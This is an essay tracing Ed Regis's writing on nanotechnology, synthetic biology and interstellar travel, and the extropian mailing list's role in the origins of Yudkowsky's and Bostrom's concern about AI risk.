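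Fifteen years later The New Atlantis still considered "Nano" the only good narrative history of how the idea began. This is compatible with Atkins's verdict, since a book can accurately report what people said even if its assessment of their claims is poor.

### Fingers, enzymes and eighteen carbon atoms

Regis had been much more careful about dates than his hero. In the 1990 interview that Henson reposted, he mentioned a slogan among the enthusiasts that nanotechnology would arrive in thirty years with luck, and in ten without it. He found both figures "wildly optimistic" and suspected that it would come eventually, but not within fifty years. Although he had already guessed at a minimum, he declined to give a date when Whelan pressed him, saying that he had no principle on which to base a guess.

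Drexler's most damaging critic, Richard Smalley, appears in "Nano" as an admirer. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who later shared a Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules, had called himself "a fan" and given Drexler's books to the university's board. By 2001 he was arguing in Scientific American that assemblers could not work. He argued that their fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat for several to fit around one reaction, and too sticky to release an atom once it had bonded to them. Garfinkel had raised the second problem in 1990. Drexler replied that assemblers would generally handle reactive groups of atoms, and admitted that he had "sometimes used language" that suggested otherwise.

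*Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) printed the exchange of letters that followed. Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, saying that assemblers, like enzymes, would not need such fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that used them could never make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes, only computers, conveyors and positioning devices that bring molecules together at the right place and angle. Smalley answered that you cannot make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He said that a robot arm would usually produce an unwanted reaction, and that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work.

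Neither man was entirely fair. Drexler wrote that he had always proposed positioning molecules rather than single atoms, but in "Engines of Creation" he described assemblers building copies of themselves "an atom or a section at a time". Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. The chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that many also work in organic solvents. The exchange left open the good question of how many reactions come out right when a machine controls where the molecules meet. Only experiments could answer it, and neither man had any to offer.

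Regis's own view cooled. The summary of his 2004 Wired profile of Drexler, *The incredible shrinking man*, described Drexler as an "industry outcast". The Foresight Institute posted a reader's complaint about the profile, *Wired article on Drexler*, with a note in which the editor doubted that the profile's writer had even read "Nanosystems", Drexler's technical book. This was a strange charge against Regis, who had written "Nano". In *Molecular Manufacturing*, published by Edge in 2009, Regis wrote that the word "nanotechnology" had sunk to being used to sell a $420 face cream, and that only Drexler's original kind could change everything. Of Smalley's objections, he wrote, "Nobody knows whether he was right about that."

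Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on silicon, working at four degrees above absolute zero. They anchored molecules to a silicon surface so that some stood upright, each with a pair of carbon atoms at the top, capped with iodine. Facing them was a second piece of silicon coated with hydrogen, from which the team had removed two hydrogen atoms to leave a reactive spot. They removed the iodine, lined the molecule up with the spot, pressed the two together and pulled them apart. The carbon pair stayed on the spot in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They repeated the operation to lay out eighteen carbon atoms in an X, and they joined new pairs to old ones to make four-atom chains. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had spent decades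 on the theory, co-wrote the paper.

The experimenters nearly always got the reaction they wanted without water or an enzyme, so Smalley was too pessimistic about pushing molecules together. He may still be right about the list. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* lists the operations so far as removing hydrogen and silicon atoms, depositing carbon fragments and bonding carbon to carbon. The gap between these experiments and Drexler's calculation is also enormous. At 93 per cent a step, the chance of getting nine steps right in a row is about even. His replicator has to place a billion atoms in 1,000 seconds, whereas Cowie and colleagues brought the surfaces together in tiny increments and took a picture after each one. Nobody has built an assembler. The dates in the slogan and Drexler's 2007 have passed, while Regis's fifty years run until 2040.

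### Engineered life with George Church

Cells already have something like an assembler in the ribosome, which builds proteins according to genetic instructions. "Regenesis: How Synthetic Biology Will Reinvent Nature and Ourselves" (2012), which Regis wrote with the Harvard geneticist George Church, is about rewriting those instructions. Church and Regis argue that engineers can redesign whole genomes to make fuels, drugs and materials, and eventually to improve people.

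Their plan for cells that resist viruses is the easiest part to check. The genetic code has sixty-four three-letter words, or codons, but they specify only twenty standard amino acids and a stop signal, so many codons are synonyms. An engineer can replace one codon with a synonym throughout a genome and then delete the part of the cell that reads the old one. The cell's own genes still work, but a virus relies on the cell to read its genes, which still contain the old codon, so the cell can't make the virus's proteins properly.

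In 2013 Church's group reported a bacterium in which it had replaced all 321 copies of one stop codon, which made the bacterium more resistant to one virus. In 2021 a team in Cambridge, England, went further with a strain that withstood several viruses. Church's laboratory then found viruses that could infect even that strain because they carry their own means of reading the missing codons, and the laboratory had to alter the code again to block them. The principle works, but a claim of resistance to all viruses includes viruses that nobody has encountered yet. Extending the method to people would be far harder, because a human genome is several hundred times as long as a bacterium's and failed attempts could not be thrown away as they are with bacteria.

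It is unclear how much of this Regis believes. The research is Church's, and because both men signed the book, readers cannot tell which hopes belong to which author. When a passage about bringing back Neanderthals, with a woman as surrogate mother, caused an uproar in January 2013, the press attributed the ideas to Church and put him in the headlines. In 1990 Regis had wanted few of the changes his subjects wanted, and co-writing the book is weak evidence that he had come to want more of them.

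Mirror life is the most ambitious proposal in the book and now the most worrying. The amino acids in living things are almost all "left-handed", and the sugars in DNA are "right-handed". A mirror organism would have both the other way round. Natural viruses could not infect it, and natural enzymes would digest it poorly. In December 2024 thirty-eight scientists, including Church, warned in *Science* that the same protection would make mirror bacteria dangerous. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, few natural predators could keep them in check, and some of the bacteria could feed on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists thought such bacteria were at least a decade away and urged that nobody create them unless strong evidence showed they would be safe.

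This is a more believable version of grey goo. In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones judged the mechanical version "probably wide of the mark", but bacteria already copy themselves about as fast as Drexler's imaginary machine, a resemblance Drexler himself had pointed out.

### Bound to one star

In the Reason article, Regis had reported that Drexler saw reaching "the limits of the possible" as a blessing. Regis's "Starbound: Interstellar Travel and the Limits of the Possible" (2025) mostly presents the limits as obstacles to interstellar travel.

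Regis's main argument is about distance. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light-years away, and the Voyager 1 probe, at 17 kilometres a second, would need about 75,000 years to travel that far. To get there in a little over forty years, a crew would have to travel at a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, a thousand-tonne ship would have about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, roughly three-quarters of all the energy humanity uses in a year, and it would still have to stop on arrival. According to the publisher's page for *Starbound* (Cambridge University Press, 2024), Regis adds that such a ship would be bigger than any spacecraft yet built, vastly expensive, and reliant on unproven technologies. He works through the proposals one by one and then asks whether anyone should be planning such a journey, a question that began with his space-ark paper.

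The extracts that the publisher chose to print from reviews of "Starbound" were favorable. Ernest Davis, in SIAM News, found the case convincing and said it showed "no reason to believe that human interstellar travel is possible". Library Journal's review was milder, describing the book as a list of limits that Regis perceives but could be wrong about. The two readings are closer than they look, because having no reason to believe something is possible doesn't prove it impossible. In the Times Literary Supplement, Richard Dunn observed that Regis means to let readers decide but leaves no doubt about his own view. Giles Sparrow, in BBC Sky at Night Magazine, noticed his "occasional incredulity at some proposed schemes" and recommended the book as a lesson about technological boosterism, though reviewers of "Nano" had taken Regis for a booster himself.

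For "Great Mambo Chicken" in 1990, it was enough that nobody could show an idea to be impossible. A starship easily met that standard because no law of nature forbids one, and the book includes Robert Forward, who designed sails for pushing spacecraft to the stars with lasers. In "Starbound", Regis expects proponents to show a technology that could do the job, and he finds that they have none. Oliver had made much the same demand of the earlier book when he asked where the robots were supposed to come from.

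The stricter standard suits the question better, since Regis is now judging whether to plan for something, not just whether it is fun to read about. But it can also mislead. Someone in 1890 could have shown that every scheme for reaching the Moon was hopelessly inadequate, and still have been wrong to conclude that no one would ever get there. Regis can reply that the nearest star is about a hundred million times farther away than the Moon.

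A harder problem for Regis comes from his own earlier Edge essay, in which he imagined assemblers making everything people need at trivial cost and declined to rule them out. If assemblers are ever built, the "vast cost" of building a starship would be a much weaker objection, but they would not reduce the energy needed to get it moving.

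## The extropians and the path to AI risk

The extropians, a mostly libertarian group of transhumanists who had formed around a magazine and an email list, hosted a conference in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994. Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler, two of the people in "Great Mambo Chicken", spoke there, and Regis came to write about the group. His article, "Meet the Extropians", appeared in Wired that October. Although the extropians made optimism a principle, two members of their email list, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, later became leading voices on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes very great harm, up to human extinction.

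### Fifty copies of a magazine

The founder, Max More, grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the London Observer, McClellan (1995) describes a boy who read X-Men comics, sketched rocket boots and found 1970s Britain miserable. As a student at Oxford, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity and met Tom Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow. More and Bell published fifty copies of the first issue of Extropy in the late summer of 1988. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) credits the magazine with bringing together the people who started the email list in 1991 and held the first conference in 1994.

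"Extropy" was a metaphor for the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) reprints the five principles More had settled on by the early 1990s: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last, which More took from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is the idea that people who deal with one another freely produce a better order than any planner could.

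A 1991 issue carried an essay by Morrow on law produced by private firms and another by More called "Order Without Orderers". In a 2002 survey of the list, 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or some kind of anarchist. By then More had replaced spontaneous order with milder principles and denied that extropianism was libertarian.

More also told McClellan that anybody could pollute the air and the oceans without paying, and that people would use them more rationally if someone owned them. This works for a lake, whose owner can charge a factory for dumping in it. But nobody can separate one part of the atmosphere from the rest, so its owner would have to own all of it and could charge everyone for breathing. Sasha Chislenko, an extropian whom Goertzel knew well, half-jokingly accepted this and said that people who couldn't pay should suffocate. Ownership is even less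 help against a machine that could kill everyone, because no owner would survive to sue its maker.

### Two reporters

Hughes takes More's explanation of his new name, a reminder "always to improve, never to be static", from "Meet the Extropians". He also says that the article greatly increased the group's visibility, but he gives no figures, and the group still seems to have been tiny. According to McClellan, five months after the article came out, the extropians had about 360 paying members, and another 500 people followed the list. The Extropy Institute, an office upstairs in More's apartment, was barely getting by. Some members found the group without Regis. One person, who described it in a message to the list in 2001, was searching the web in about 1994 for places to stay in Rome. The top result was the "Romana Machado World Headquarters", the home page of an extropian who worked at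 Apple.

McClellan spent a Sunday at a members' meeting in an apartment in Culver City. A young man called Jay Prime Positive told him that after uploading he wanted several bodies, at least one of them female. As they parted, Jay tried his own version of the extropian handshake, which ends with a leap towards the stars, but the ceiling was too low. Like Regis in 1990, McClellan found his subjects funny without writing them off. He felt drawn in by More's calm arguments, and he pointed out that scientists in respectable laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

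More said that he published only what seemed scientifically possible, and that extropian ideas needed no new physics. This was close to Regis's own rule. More also said that extropians simply followed a chain of thought further than most people were willing to. That is also how such thinking goes wrong, because each step adds another chance of error. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is about one in three.

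Nobody in McClellan's article worries about intelligent machines. The extropians even had a word, "disasturbation", for the news media's love of catastrophe.

### The second stage of a rocket

Moravec expected machines to replace people, but he didn't seem to mind. In a 1993 exchange that Goertzel quotes, the critic Mark Dery asked him what his robots would mean for society and the economy. Moravec answered that this was largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He asked whether it matters to us now that the dinosaurs are extinct. Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but found the remark hard to reconcile with More's hope for superhumans who "exude benevolence".

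So at least one prominent extropian already had the forecast that now alarms people. He just didn't think that it described a disaster.

Yudkowsky was seventeen in November 1996 and expected a much happier outcome. Members of the list had talked about contacting someone who had praised nanotechnology in an interview with Fortune, but none had done it, so Yudkowsky did. In six numbered lines, he explained the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. He reasoned that computers double in power every eighteen months. Once they match human researchers, they do the research themselves, and every doubling makes them work twice as fast. The first doubling then takes eighteen months, the next nine, and the next four and a half. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds thirty-six months, so three years after computers catch up with people, computing power "goes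 to infinity".

To estimate the date, Yudkowsky put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of 1996 at 10¹². Closing that gap takes about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, and adding the last three years makes twenty-eight. He gave the date as approximately 2025 and told his correspondent that human history would end in less than thirty years. He cheerfully called the argument implausible. He wrote that it was too optimistic because bacteria doubling in a dish don't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

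The thirty years in Yudkowsky's forecast ran out in November 2026. The hardware came early, with supercomputers passing 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2018, but matching the brain's speed didn't make a computer able to do research. In other respects the forecast looks much better now than it did for most of those thirty years. AI systems have proved conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. But Yudkowsky's six lines didn't account for the fact that a chip factory doesn't run faster when its designers think faster.

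Most other extropian predictions put the date too early. In 1995 Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither has happened. Around February 1998 Yudkowsky told the list that he owned a "Singularity 2005" T-shirt. Members polled in 2002 expected, on average, that the next event to "radically reshape the future of humanity" would come in 2017. That guess now looks lucky, because in 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, though hardly anyone at the time saw it as a turning point in history.

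### From grey goo to unfriendly AI

In *Raised in Technophilia*, an essay he wrote about a decade afterwards, Yudkowsky described how he first noticed the danger. At nine he had read "A Step Farther Out", Jerry Pournelle's reply to the Club of Rome, whose gloomy forecast had also prompted Drexler's work. He grew up thinking that people who warned about the risks of technology wanted either applause or to regulate it out of existence. In 1997 or 1998, he debated with fellow technophiles whether people could defend themselves against hostile nanotechnology.

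Some extropians thought that defence would be easy and talked of unassailable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. He also pointed out that nobody could secure even a computer network, even though people can observe and control every one and zero in it. By the end of the argument, he had realised for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth might die out.

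Yudkowsky then decided that AI had to come as fast as possible, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already been planning to speed up AI, and this gave him another reason. The plan makes sense if the AI is benevolent, since it could then protect people from the goo, but a hostile or indifferent AI is worse than the goo because it can plan. He later saw the decision as a mistake and said that it had taken "a stronger boot to the head" to make him realise it.

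The essay doesn't say whether this debate took place on the extropian list, but the list's archive contains what looks like the same quarrel. In Yudkowsky's *HUMOR*, a skit from 1999, grey goo is about to eat a building and everyone in it. Someone reasons that if the goo replicates, it must be alive, and therefore biological. Robin Hanson, an economist on the list, breaks the glass of an emergency case, takes out a dictionary and confirms this. Everyone celebrates, believing that biological goo can't eat their building.

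In 2000 Yudkowsky was still trying to build AI. According to Goertzel, he was designing a "seed AI", a fairly simple program that could rewrite its own code to become smarter and smarter. The Singularity Institute, which grew out of discussions on Yudkowsky's email list, was devoted to the project. In 2001 he published a long plan for making such an AI friendly to people, but over the next few years he concluded that he had badly underestimated how hard this would be. On his website he tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

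Yudkowsky's forecast changed much less than his attitude to it. In both 1996 and 2006, he expected a machine to improve itself very quickly and then decide what happened to everyone. But he had at first assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. Once he gave up that assumption, the speed that had delighted him became the main problem, because people would have no time to correct a mistake.

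The change also put Yudkowsky at odds with extropian politics. Hughes thought the Singularity appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action. Markets rely on trial and error, which would not work if an error caused extinction. In a 2023 Time article, Yudkowsky called for governments to stop large AI training runs everywhere, by force if necessary.

Most of the list doesn't seem to have followed Yudkowsky. Hughes wrote in 2002 that when members discussed possible catastrophes, they generally dismissed them as easy to fix or worth the risk. Hanson took the question more seriously but disagreed with Yudkowsky's answer, and the two argued in a long series of blog posts, later collected as a book, about "foom", the idea that one AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought the first machine to take off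 would win everything. Hanson was still defending something like spontaneous order, and expected many firms and machines to make progress together by trading and copying improvements, as people have done in the past.

The archive doesn't show when extropians first argued about such dangers. In the early years only paying members could read the list, they weren't allowed to pass its messages on, and nobody archived them. When Yudkowsky (1999) learned this, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

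### What came from Regis, and what from the list

Longtime readers of Yudkowsky say that he has named "Great Mambo Chicken" and Drexler's "Engines of Creation" among the books that made him a transhumanist. Podcast Mentions' *#368* (2023) lists both books among those that came up in his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that March, and a machine-made summary on Summify describes Regis's book as one he read in his youth, but neither quotes him.

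The dates fit well with Yudkowsky having learned about cryonics from Regis's book. He says in *That Magical Click* that he grasped the basic case for cryonics at eleven, and he turned eleven in September 1990, the autumn the book came out. A book that opens with Dora Kent's frozen head would be a likely place for a child to meet the idea, though the dates alone don't prove that he met it there. However, when Yudkowsky (2001) recommended more than twenty books and series for a very bright ten-year-old, he included "Engines of Creation" but not "Great Mambo Chicken". This is weak evidence, since people leave out books they have loved for many reasons.

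He probably read Regis early and may well have got his first picture of a transhumanist future from him. But he is very unlikely to have learned to fear AI from the book, because six years after it appeared he was still writing to strangers that the Singularity was good news.

The evidence for Bostrom's path is much better. He took part in the list, and in 1997 he organised the World Transhumanist Association for people who shared the extropians' hopes but not necessarily their politics. Transhumanist academics in his circle started the Journal of Transhumanism. In 2002, after it had been renamed the Journal of Evolution and Technology, it published one of the founding papers on AI risk, in which Bostrom defined "existential risk" and counted a badly programmed superintelligence among the threats.

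Some of Regis's readers took the same path. Feynman, an engineer and the son of the physicist whose talk Regis emphasized in "Nano", discovered the extropians in about 1992. He has been in such circles ever since and is now part of the community around LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded. He recalls that the community gathered around him without any effort on his part.

### Whether the ancestry matters

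In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that this history helps explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most of what people can do. They blame seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL, the first two being transhumanism and extropianism. They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, and include in them both people who expect AGI to bring utopia and people who fear it will kill everyone. Their account gets some support from a racist message that Bostrom sent to the extropian mailing list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in January 2023.

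The usual reply is that an argument's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. *superlative summary* (2007), a post on the critic Dale Carrico's blog, already contains this reply. It goes through Carrico's complaints about transhumanists one by one, with a sympathetic opponent's answers. The opponent agreed that libertarian ideologues were common among transhumanists and frustrating, but denied that this affected the argument about AI. The reply is logically correct. The argument about AI is also older than the extropians, so discrediting More and his friends doesn't answer it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that designs better machines, and he added that it would have to be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

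Still, most people can't check the argument for themselves, so they rely partly on how many clever people accept it. If those people met on one email list, which they had joined because they already expected superintelligence, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers. The novelist Charlie Stross made a similar point on the list in 2001. He blamed its group-think on More's principles and on a founding circle of Americans who came largely from science fiction fandom and the technology business of Northern California. This gave outsiders a good reason to discount the alarm in 2005, but that reason is weaker now that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to create modern AI and had no part in the extropian movement, are also alarmed.

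Yudkowsky's change of mind required him to give up only his confidence that the machine would be good. He could still believe that it was coming soon and would matter more than anything else. Gebru and Torres can grant that he was sincere, since he reached a conclusion he had not wanted, and still say that he never questioned the part of his view they object to.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. Engineers test a product against its intended uses, but nobody can specify those uses for a machine meant to do everything, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. They conclude that companies should build systems for definite purposes and give up on AGI. Yudkowsky also wants companies to stop trying to build AGI, though for quite different reasons.
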